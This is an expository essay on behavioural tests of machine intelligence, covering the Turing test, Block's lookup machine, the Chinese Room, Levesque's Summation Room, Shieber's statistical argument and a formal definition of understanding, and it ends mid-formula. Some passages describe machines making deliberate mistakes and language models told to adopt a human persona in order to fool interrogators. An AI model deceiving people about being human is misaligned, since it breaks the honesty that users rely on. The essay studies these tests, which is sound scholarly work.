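# Behavioural Tests of Machine Intelligence: Answering, Asking, Selecting and Acting, and Whether They Show Understanding

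## The Turing test and the difference between capability and understanding

In a behavioural test of machine intelligence, the examiner looks only at what a system does and not at how it works inside, much as a teacher marking an exam sees only the answers. Researchers have proposed such tests since 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which a computer has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Most of the systems they test today are language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Engineers train these models to predict text, and usually train them further to answer questions, reason and use tools.

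People disagree about what success in such a test shows, and the dispute is older than computers. A pupil might learn the multiplication table by heart without knowing what multiplication is. The pupil always answers fifty-six when the teacher asks for seven eights, but has no idea what to do when asked how many chairs there are in seven rows of eight. Capability means what a system can reliably do on a stated range of tasks, and this pupil's capability is perfect over the range of the table. Understanding is the quality people normally infer from a right answer, and the pupil seems to lack it. The teacher found this out by asking a different sort of question. But a pupil could learn the chairs-and-rows problems by rote too, and it is not obvious that any number of further questions would conclusively distinguish understanding from rote learning.

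A single answer can also mislead about ability. A pupil who can multiply may get a problem wrong because of a fever, and one who can't may copy the right answer from a neighbour. Psychologists and linguists therefore distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how that ability shows on one occasion under particular conditions.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" but within a paragraph replaced it with one that an experiment could decide. Answering the original question would require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions came from how people commonly use the words, the question would have to be settled by an opinion poll, an idea Turing thought absurd.

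Turing's experiment starts from a party game. An interrogator sits in a separate room and exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, whom he knows only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead him, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as he is when the players are a man and a woman. In the version most later writers treat as standard, the hidden players are a machine and a person of either sex, and the interrogator has to say which is the person.

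Typing hides the witness's voice and appearance, which Turing counted as an advantage because he saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. The interrogator may ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate after fifteen seconds, and takes half a minute to add 34957 to 70764, answering 105621 instead of 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, he later says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

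Turing offered success in the game as a sufficient but not a necessary sign of thinking. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does, and so lose. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble us if some machine nevertheless plays well. So failure shows rather little about whether a machine can think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie and would therefore lose as soon as it was asked "Are you a machine?"

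Turing also made a forecast that people have often mistaken for the test's pass mark. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges in a 2014 competition, some announced that it had passed. But the duration and the percentage come from the forecast. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2024) points out in *The Turing Test* that, for the test itself, Turing never said how long a game should last or how many games a machine should play.

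Turing's paper also considers the rote learner. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt, and know that it has written it. Turing replied that examiners already play the imitation game without the second witness, in an oral examination called a viva voce, to discover whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning the sonnet-writing machine about its first line. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison,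 the machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. The examiner asks these questions because memorising the sonnet would not help the machine answer them.

### What a pass would be evidence of

Many writers have taken Turing's game as a definition of intelligence. An operational definition defines a quality by a procedure that decides whether something has it, much as a geologist can define "harder" by which of two minerals scratches the other. French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, describes Turing's proposal as a simple operational definition of intelligence, and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges reads it the same way. On this reading, whatever behaves intelligently is intelligent, so a pass settles the question. In the early 1980s, Ned Block and John Searle challenged this claim by imagining systems that give all the right replies but understand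 nothing.

Reading the test as a definition of thinking is a weak interpretation of Turing. A definition needs conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, and he claimed only that doing well was sufficient. In a 1952 BBC discussion he said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking," which Proudfoot quotes against the definition reading in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, Proudfoot (2020) also asks why someone who equated thinking with behaviour would design a contest of deception with a human rival, when he could have set the machine a series of tasks and marked the results.

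The philosopher James Moor defended a different reading, on which a pass is inductive evidence of intelligence. He argued in 1976 that we believe other people think because their thinking is part of a theory that explains what they do, and that this theory supposes certain processes inside them. We could come to know in the same way that a computer thinks. New evidence can always overturn such a conclusion, as it would if we learned that a person was running the machine by remote control.

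Evidence also comes in amounts, and elementary probability gives the amount. For a system that has passed some test,

$$\frac{P(\text{understands}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{does not}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{understands})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{does not})}\times\frac{P(\text{understands})}{P(\text{does not})}$$

The last fraction is the odds of understanding before the test, and the fraction before it is the factor by which the result changes those odds. Suppose the teacher thinks it equally likely that the pupil does or doesn't understand multiplication. If nine in ten pupils would get full marks on the table whether they understood it or had only memorised it, the ratio is 1 and the teacher learns nothing from a pass. If eight in ten pupils who understand would get full marks on the chairs-and-rows problems, but only one in twenty of those who had memorised the table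 would, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, and the odds become sixteen to one in favour of understanding. These numbers are invented, but in general a pass is stronger evidence of understanding the harder it is to pass without it. Nobody has such figures for the imitation game, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists factors that should affect them, chiefly the length of the questioning, the skill of the people involved and the number of separate sessions.

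Proudfoot thinks the inductive reading gets Turing wrong as well. In the 1952 discussion, Turing's colleague Max Newman remarked that the rules don't allow anyone to go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, and Turing agreed. On Proudfoot's own reading, a machine is intelligent if it seems so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game, just as a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. This fits a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" that depends as much on the observer's state of mind as on the thing observed. Proudfoot's reading may well be the best account of what Turing thought, but it is less useful to the teacher, who wants to know something about the pupil.

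In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad (2001) sets aside Turing's intentions and considers what passing the test is evidence of. Turing did not prove that anything that passes must think, but he did more than show how a computer might trick people. Anyone who dismisses a pass as a trick needs to offer a better way to tell whether a machine thinks, and Harnad holds that the proposed alternatives are either arbitrary or more thorough versions of the same test.

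### The three-party experiment

For decades the argument was hypothetical, because simple questioning exposed the programs entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the game. Language models changed this. In a simplified two-party version, where a judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is human, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and its successor GPT-4o 77% of the time. This version is easier for the machine, though, because the judge has no human witness to compare it with and doesn't know how many of the witnesses are machines.

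Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, restored the third player. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person on one side and a machine on the other, and could write anything in messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the human. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages each.

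The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played under two sets of instructions. One told the model little more than that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. The other also told it to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A third study, with 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, used fifteen-minute games and tested GPT-5, because OpenAI had by then withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

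| Machine witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

A machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance, meaning that the share of games in which they judge it to be the human is not measurably below 50%. Interrogators who guessed without paying attention would pass any machine, so ELIZA served as a check. Interrogators easily beat chance against ELIZA, so they were not just guessing. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, they did worse than chance in both groups, choosing the machine over the actual human in 73% of games overall.

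The persona also illustrates the difference between competence and performance. Across the two groups, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time with the extra instructions and 36% of the time without them. The model was the same in both conditions, so a researcher who had tried only the plain instructions might have concluded that it could not pass the test.

### Why the pass settled little

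Reports of programs passing the test had never had much effect on the field, as Pantsar (2025) observed in *Intelligence is not deception*, and the three-party result didn't have much either. In October 2025, months after the first version of that result came out, computer scientists and philosophers met at the Royal Society in London for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper and agreed that it was time to retire the test. The main complaint was that people are too easy to fool, according to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* in Communications of the ACM. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, granted that they arguably pass but still called them "deeply flawed imitators".

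The experiment itself provides better reasons than these. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were mostly about style and the flow of the conversation, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by displaying knowledge, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

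In psychology, a test's construct validity is how well it measures the general ability it is meant to measure. The five-minute game has poor construct validity as a test of intelligence, as the bottom two rows of the table show. Across both groups, ELIZA won 23% of its games and GPT-4o won 21%, even though GPT-4o could write working programs and pass professional examinations and ELIZA only matches keywords to stock replies. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI.

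Jones and Bergen do not accept that the pass was all superficial tricks, and they have a fair point. In the three-party game, a machine can lose through a superficial slip, but to win half the time it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. They also argue that the game has an advantage over its main rival, the fixed benchmark, which is a standard list of questions with known answers. A high benchmark score may reflect memorised answers or shortcuts, whereas a live interrogator can follow up on a weak reply. This only helps if interrogators do follow up, and few of theirs did. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Ordinary users mostly have friendly conversations, and an expert examiner who probes aggressively may reach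 the opposite verdict on the same machine. Jones and Bergen leave expert interrogators and games of an hour or more to future work.

### The puzzle in late 2026

By late 2026, language models had solved famous mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades, but leading models still missed some questions that most people find easy. If a person had written the proofs, nobody would doubt their understanding, but the easy mistakes would make a teacher suspect rote learning. A short chat about hobbies and the weather does not help resolve this conflict, so researchers have turned to tests much closer to Turing's oral examination.

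These tests examine four abilities: answering, asking, selecting and acting. Schools test answering the most, and it is the ability whose tests are most undermined by memorised replies. Asking means finding the question whose answer would be most informative. In the Questioning Turing Test, a variant of Turing's game, the machine asks the questions. Selecting means picking out what matters from mostly irrelevant material. Acting means using what one has found in surroundings that change in response. Discovery is a fifth kind of evidence, because a pupil reciting the multiplication table can repeat only what somebody already knew, and the mathematical results of 2026 have made it hard to ignore.

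## Whether behaviour alone can prove understanding

A teacher who suspects a pupil of rote learning can ask another question, but this wouldn't help if the pupil had memorised an answer to everything the teacher might ask. No human pupil could memorise that much, but a machine can store more answers. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, traces this worry to 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a designer could in principle give a machine a stored response to every possible input. They wrote that the machine would satisfy Turing's criterion but would not fit our usual idea of thinking.

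### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block developed this remark into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first looked for the best behavioural definition of intelligence, and considered defining it as the capacity to reply sensibly in conversation, whatever the other party says. This works better than defining it as passing a test, since a system can pass by luck or fail because it doesn't want to pass. People who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still have the capacity. The definition also escapes a standard objection to behavioural accounts of the mind, that a perfect actor could show every sign of pain without feeling any. It is much harder to see how someone without intelligence could perfectly pretend to have it.

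Block then described a machine that does that. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour. A large and clever team with a very large grant could in principle list all the conversations in which one party's remarks are always sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might work out what a particular person would say, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha. The machine stores this list. When the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the examiner answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

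The machine satisfies the definition because it has a sensible reply to anything the examiner might type, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in exactly that context. Block compares it with Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until we learn that he copies each one's moves against the other.

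Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a thesis he calls psychologism. If it is true, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them be intelligent. Block denies that this is prejudice against minds unlike ours. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work on quite different principles from human ones. He says that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be chauvinism. Psychologism only requires that at least one kind of process, such as searching a list of ready-made conversations, doesn't count as intelligent. Block admits that he can't say precisely what a machine that works this way lacks, beyond a certain "richness" in how it processes information. He doesn't think he needs to, because we could reject a definition of life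 that implied paper clips are alive without having a better definition.

Block argued that his machine refutes the definition even if nobody could build it, because the definition is a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely conceivable counterexample refutes a claim of that sort. The objection that nobody could build it rests on the number of strings involved. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words, a figure Block called arbitrary, and an hour's test takes about a hundred of them, there are $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

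The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested repairing the definition by requiring the system to produce its replies without an exponential explosion, in which each further step of the conversation multiplies the resources it needs. Block answered that this already concedes psychologism, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thought the condition was hard to state properly. If the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of the lookup machine might qualify, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not.

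Block's argument succeeds against the definition, but it is less clear that it should bother the teacher, who wants evidence about an actual pupil. The pupil in Block's argument could not exist, so the argument does not make a real pupil any more likely to pass without understanding.

### The Chinese Room

A year earlier, the American philosopher John Searle had described a more famous case in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in more symbols, which are questions in Chinese, although he doesn't know this. By following the book, he passes back symbols that are good answers. To the people outside, the room seems to contain a Chinese speaker, but Searle doesn't understand any Chinese.

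Searle's argument applies to every program, not only to an exceptionally stupid one like that of Block's machine. Even if the book contained the most sophisticated program anyone will ever write, Searle would learn from it only what to do with the shapes of the symbols, not what they mean. A computer running the program has nothing that Searle lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. Searle directed the argument against what he called "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He accepted that some machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines.

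The most common answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. Its proponents grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say he is only one component, like the processor in a computer. They hold that understanding belongs to the whole system of man, instructions, stored symbols and scratch paper. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and converse in Chinese outside the room. He would then be the entire system, and he would still not know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

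Some critics deny that the man who memorises the book becomes the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, David Cole and Block compared the case to multiple personality, with two distinct persons in one head. Cole pointed out that if somebody asked in Chinese how tall the speaker was, or what they had eaten for breakfast, the answers would come from the program and would not be Searle's. This leads to the virtual mind reply, that running the program may create a new mind distinct from the man who runs it. Similarly, one games console can run a clever character and a stupid one at the same time, both distinct from the console.

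The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose found it implausible that some disembodied understanding could accompany the man's calculations without affecting his own consciousness. The idea does sound odd, but the man's report that he understands nothing can't settle the question, because he would say the same if the virtual mind reply were correct.

Defenders of the robot reply concede more to Searle, accepting that a program shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is. But they argue that a computer with cameras, wheels and arms could learn as a child does, by seeing and handling things. Searle replied that the cameras would only send the man in the room more symbols. According to the other minds reply, which is close to Turing's own view, we credit other people with understanding based on what they do, so we have no good reason to treat the room differently.

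### The Summation Room

Searle said very little about what was in the book. Levesque (2009), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thought in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* that Searle's argument depends on this. If the book were a Chinese course for English speakers, with vocabulary, grammar and plenty of examples, whoever memorised it would learn Chinese. Searle's argument requires a book that produces perfect conversation and that a person could memorise without learning Chinese. Levesque doubted that such a book could exist. Nobody knows what a book for Chinese would look like, so he used a simpler room to make his argument.

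In the Summation Room, a person who can't add receives a sheet of twenty ten-digit numbers and uses a book to find their sum. The book has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on through twenty levels. The person follows the numbers on the sheet through these levels to an entry of at most twelve digits, copies it out and hands it back. Levesque agrees with Searle that this person is not adding, even if they memorise the book and their behaviour looks exactly like addition from the outside.

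The trouble is the size of the book. It needs one entry for every possible list of twenty numbers:

$$\left(10^{10}\right)^{20} = 10^{200}$$

Levesque assumes the universe has about $10^{100}$ atoms, so every atom would have to store $10^{100}$ entries. Leaving most of the entries out doesn't help, because in 2009 the largest store anyone could build held about $10^{20}$. If the examiner picks the numbers at random, the chance that a book of that size contains the right entry is 1 in $10^{180}$.

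A much smaller book does the job, and it doesn't assume that the reader knows any arithmetic. It contains a table with ten rows and ten columns, each labelled 0 to 9, and four procedures:

1. For two digits, find the entry where the row of one meets the column of the other. Row 7 and column 8 give 15.
2. For one digit and a three-digit number, use the table three times. Take 7 and 058. Look up 7 with the last digit, 8, which gives 15, and write down the 5. Look up the remaining 1 with the middle digit, 5, which gives 06, and write the 6 to the left of the 5. Look up the remaining 0 with the first digit, 0, which gives 00, and write a 0 in front. The result is 065.
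3. For a column of twenty digits, start from a given three-digit number and apply procedure 2 with each digit in turn.
4. For the whole list, apply procedure 3 to the rightmost column, starting from 000. Write down the last digit of the result. Put a 0 before the other two digits and use that number to start the next column to the left. After the tenth column, write down all three digits.

The person does 600 lookups, but the table has only a hundred entries. We can see that 7 and 58 make 65, but the pamphlet never mentions adding, and it could use unfamiliar symbols in place of the digits. Levesque holds that whoever memorises the pamphlet and follows it really is adding. Most of us learned to add in much the same way. The person may not realise they are adding, just as Bob, who speaks French, may not know that he speaks Alice's first language if he doesn't know where she is from.

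Levesque then considers whether a more devious book could produce the sums without addition. He imagines a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, $10^{20}$ answers in all. The person uses it to combine the first number with the second, the result with the third, and so on, keeping track of what carries over. Levesque counts this as adding too, because it treats each ten-digit number as a single digit in a very large number system. The same method in binary needs a table of only four entries. Whatever the size of the table, adding differs from looking up because a person who adds breaks the problem into parts, looks up the answers to the parts and combines them, and could handle a longer list with hardly any change to the method. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the person could look up each answer in one step and would not know how to add.

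Levesque argues, without strictly proving it, that every book small enough to exist is a way of adding. Once lookup is impossible, he says, the only option left is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together, and we would call any such procedure addition, however bizarre. Similarly, in 1962 Karatsuba and Ofman published a procedure that multiplies long numbers in far fewer steps than the school method. It looks nothing like the school method, but everyone calls it multiplication. Levesque's argument seems convincing for sums, where every digit of the answer has to be right.

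Searle can still respond that the person who has memorised the pamphlet is much like the pupil who knew the multiplication table but was stumped by the rows of chairs. The person can add, but may not know that the symbols have anything to do with quantities, just as Searle doesn't know which word means "hamburger". Levesque shows, as he set out to, that the person knows how to add, but this doesn't settle whether the person understands addition. A book for conversation would have to deal with questions about chairs and hamburgers as well as sums, so its user would have a much broader ability, but Searle would still say that the user was only matching symbols to symbols.

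### From sums to conversation

Levesque believes that his result carries over to conversation. The Summation Room only ever answers a 200-character message with a 12-character one. If even this is too complex for a lookup table, then an open-ended conversation in Chinese must be too. He is clearly right about complete tables, but his argument about sums depends on three features that conversation lacks.

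Stock replies can work in conversation, where many replies are acceptable and some fit almost anything, but they don't help the room with sums, which each have exactly one right answer. The chatbot ELIZA would respond to any sentence containing the word "father" with something like "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Levesque accepts that such tricks work when the conversation is restricted enough. His example is a speaker who says nothing but "I love the Yankees!" and so passes for a fanatical baseball fan. He therefore limits his claim to conversations that are unrestricted and as long as necessary.

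The examiner in the Summation Room also picks numbers at random, which makes a partial table useless. But people don't choose their remarks at random. Many conversations open with one of a few greetings and move on to one of a few topics, so a table of common exchanges would cover a much larger share of what examiners actually type than of what they could type.

We can recognise addition when we read Levesque's pamphlet because we know what adding consists of. People don't agree on what understanding Chinese consists of. If we had a book of manageable size that produced perfect Chinese, we would know from its size that it wasn't a lookup table, but we might well still disagree about whether its user understood anything.

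### Passing as statistical proof

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, and that passing a test therefore doesn't logically entail intelligence. But in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) argues that a pass does rule out Block's machine if we add only a tiny chance of error and the assumption that the machine fits inside the universe.

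In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange of messages that convinces one party, the verifier, that the other, the prover, knows or can do something. Shieber's example uses two networks, each with thousands of points joined by lines. The prover claims that no relabelling of the points would turn one network into the other. Checking this directly would take the verifier far too long, so she secretly picks one of the networks at random, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the claim is true, a capable prover can always tell. If it is false, the scrambled copy gives no clue and the prover can only guess. A guesser passes $k$ rounds with probability $1/2^k$, or about one in a thousand for ten rounds. The verifier never gets a proof in the ordinary sense, but she can make the chance of error as small as she likes by adding rounds.

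Shieber treats a series of Turing tests in a similar way. Imagine throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If three out of four darts land in the red, you might have been lucky, but if 75 out of 100 do, the red area almost certainly covers more than half the board. The board represents everything an examiner might say, and the red area represents everything to which the machine would respond sensibly. Suppose we say that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. If a machine falls short of this, the probability that it will still do well on more than three quarters of $k$ randomly chosen sequences is less than

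$$e^{-k/16}$$

This is about 1 in 500 for a hundred tests and about 1 in $10^{27}$ for a thousand. The exact thresholds don't matter much, since changing them only changes how many tests the examiner needs.

The next step is to rule out memorisation. From the sample of replies, the examiner can infer that the machine would respond sensibly to a large share of all possible questions. Storing replies only to the questions asked would take little space, but a table that covers any fixed share of all possible questions grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. English is predictable enough that each extra character only about doubles the number of plausible texts, so a test of $n$ characters needs something like $2^n$ stored entries, and beyond some length the table can't fit in the universe.

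To find that length, Shieber assumed that storing one bit takes at least a cube about $10^{-35}$ metres across, which gives $10^{105}$ bits per cubic metre. Taking the universe to be 15 billion years old, he estimated that the part of it that could affect any given place is at most about $10^{79}$ cubic metres. That volume could hold $10^{184}$ bits, which he generously rounded up to $10^{200}$. Since $2^{n}$ passes $10^{200}$ when $n$ is about 670, a test of 670 characters, or 140 words, is too long for any lookup table. Speaking 140 words at an ordinary rate takes less than a minute.

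Shieber also discussed other figures for the universe's capacity. The table applies his calculation to each, assuming, as he did, five characters per word and 200 words per minute.

| Storage capacity of the universe | Basis | Longest test a table could pass |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{200}$ bits | Shieber's rounded-up estimate | 670 characters, under a minute |
| $10^{120}$ bits | Limit set by surface area, from research on quantum gravity | 400 characters, about 25 seconds |
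| $10^{90}$ bits | Seth Lloyd's count of quantum states | 300 characters, about 20 seconds |
| $10^{1200}$ bits | Supposing that the first estimate is too low by 1,000 orders of magnitude | 4,000 characters, about 4 minutes |

Block had suggested that if matter were infinitely divisible, his machine's tapes might fit into a human head. Shieber replies that the limit set by surface area holds however finely matter divides. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), a later paper by Shieber, adds the constraint that a real machine must fetch the right entry in time to reply. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he says that under the new calculation memorising machines can pass only tests lasting a few seconds.

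The calculation alone doesn't prove intelligence. Shieber assumes that anything with a general capacity for sensible conversation, and without an exponentially large store, is intelligent. He claims only that Block's argument fails to show otherwise, and allows that a different argument might succeed. The error bound also assumes that the examiner draws questions at random from everything that could be asked. Shieber notes that examiners can do better by choosing each question based on earlier replies. They can also do much worse, as Jones and Bergen's interrogators probably did by making small talk.

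Interactive proofs have two other weaknesses. They convince only the verifier, because anyone else has to trust that the verifier chose the questions freely. A transcript of a machine's impressive conversation therefore proves little to a reader, since the machine's makers may have picked topics they knew it could handle. The proof can also fail when the machine takes two tests at once. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two simultaneous Turing tests by forwarding each judge's messages to the other, which is Jones's chess trick applied to conversation.

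### Whether a lookup table could be intelligent

Levesque and Shieber both accept Block's view that a lookup table, if one existed, would be unintelligent. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, questioned this view in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He first calculated how big the table would be. Even if the judge has to write mostly in the 10,000 most common words and can type at most 500 characters at a time, there are more than $10^{367}$ possible messages at each turn. An hour's conversation would require about $10^{17,500}$ entries.

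McDermott then asked where the entries would come from. Block's answer was a team of writers, but McDermott thinks this disqualifies the machine. If an actor sits behind the screen and answers the judge live as Aunt Bertha, that is plainly cheating. Now suppose that a crowd of actors stays one turn ahead of the judge, each recording an answer to one possible next message, and the machine plays whichever recording fits. The judge is still talking to the actors, only with a delay. The actors could work two or three turns ahead, or finish the whole hour in advance, and McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops communicating with them. If he is right, the table is a channel to other people's minds and doesn't show whether a machine could pass the test without a mind.

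McDermott offers another way to make Block's table. Suppose cognitive science eventually produces a program that models a person's mind well enough to converse as Aunt Bertha would. The program reads a message, consults and updates its store of beliefs, replies, and waits for the next message. Software engineers have tools that rewrite programs to run faster without changing what they do, for instance by replacing an instruction to do something three times with three copies of the instruction. McDermott shows that a series of such rewritings would turn the model into Block's table. Since the judge can send only finitely many messages, the program can have a separate branch for each one, with the reply worked out beforehand. Repeating this for every turn that fits into the hour produces a huge list of instructions of the form "if the judge has said this and then this, reply with that". None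 of the steps changes how the program behaves, and McDermott finds no plausible step at which it would stop being intelligent. So if the original program has a mind, we can't simply assume that the table lacks one.

This argument has two problems. First, a series of small steps can remove a property even if no single step does. Someone who loses one hair at a time ends up bald, though no particular hair made the difference. The second problem comes from McDermott's treatment of the actors. Working out every reply beforehand means running the model of Aunt Bertha on every message the judge might send. Any thinking happens then, and the table records the results. If a recording of the actors' answers only passes on the actors' thoughts, a recording of the model's answers seems only to pass on the model's. McDermott calls the rewriting mindless, but it includes carrying out the model's reactions.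 Block's conclusion about the table therefore seems to stand.

McDermott is more persuasive when he argues that the part of a lookup program that looks up answers need not be the part that understands. People who compare the program to a person consulting a book tend to conclude that it knows as little as that person would, but the person corresponds to only that one small part. This is the systems reply again, and it works equally well against the Chinese Room.

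### Shallow methods that would fit

No amount of intelligent behaviour logically guarantees understanding, because a system like Block's is conceivable. In practice, though, we can rule out a complete lookup table. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's experiment, consists of 405 billion adjustable numbers, and a table for even a one-minute conversation would need vastly more. The model must therefore produce its replies by a method that needs less storage.

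Many compact methods are shallow, however. Block suggested a hybrid, with a fairly small stock of canned conversations and "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. He thought it might do as well as most people, since people get bored, misread questions and wander off the subject. McDermott called such proposals bad AI research. A program can store the judge's name and insert it where needed, so that one branch of the table serves for every name, but such savings barely reduce $10^{17,500}$. McDermott put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that tricks would be enough, and in 2013 he was certain that no chatbot could pass the test. Language models have since passed a five-minute version. They learned their methods in training instead of relying on hand-written tricks, but neither the pass nor their size shows whether those methods amount to understanding.

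The limits on storage show that a successful system must generalise to questions whose answers it has not stored, but not that it uses the right concept to do so. Suppose a pupil has learned to add whenever a problem contains the word "altogether". The rule takes up little memory and gives the right answer to an unlimited number of new problems. But if asked how many chairs there are altogether in seven rows of eight, the pupil will answer fifteen instead of fifty-six. A teacher who suspects the rule can expose it with that one question, but one who draws questions at random from a textbook in which "altogether" nearly always means addition may never ask it, and may give the pupil full marks.

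## Answering questions: a statistical test of understanding

A teacher who wants to catch the "altogether" rule has to decide which problems belong on the exam and how many of them the pupil must get right. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) turns these decisions into a mathematical definition of understanding. Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham, computer scientists at the University of British Columbia and Stanford who also worked at the AI company AI21 Labs, were impatient with the debate about language models. Sceptics said that the models lacked semantics, a world model or any intention to communicate, but didn't say clearly what would count as having these things. In their view, the discussion ended with one side asserting that a world model is necessary and the other denying it.

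### Scope, scores and ridiculous answers

Understanding is always of a particular subject, such as arithmetic, magnetism or Buddhism. In *Machine understanding*, a review that draws on philosophy and cognitive science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues also call for more precise questions about what a system understands. Leyton-Brown and Shoham define the subject precisely, as a set of questions with a probability for each, which they call the scope.

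A word like "arithmetic" leaves the scope unclear, since we expect more of a prizewinning mathematician than of a fifteen-year-old. We can fix the scope with a procedure for generating questions, such as drawing two numbers between 0 and 1,000,000 and one of the four operations. The pupil who memorised the multiplication table would get full marks if the scope were the table, but Leyton-Brown and Shoham say that natural subjects are never that small. A scope should also include the natural rewordings of each question, so that nobody can pass by learning only one wording.

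Formally, a domain has four parts:

- $Q$, a set of questions
- $\Delta$, a probability distribution over the questions, which can give more weight to common, important or difficult ones
- $A$, a set of answers that includes "I don't know"
- $S$, a scoring function that gives each answer to each question a mark from 0 to 1

An answer with a mark of 0 is "ridiculous". If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the examiner might give "Sydney" a low mark and "Napoleon" a 0. The mark for "I don't know" depends on the question. It deserves a very low mark, perhaps even 0, as an answer to "What is 1 + 1?" But in 2024 it was an excellent answer to the question of whether P = NP, a famous open problem about what kinds of puzzles computers can solve quickly.

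An agent, human or machine, understands the scope if its answers meet two conditions. Its average score has to reach a passing grade, $PG$, which might be 0.7:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\Delta}\big[S(q,\mathrm{ans}(q))\big]\ \ge\ PG$$

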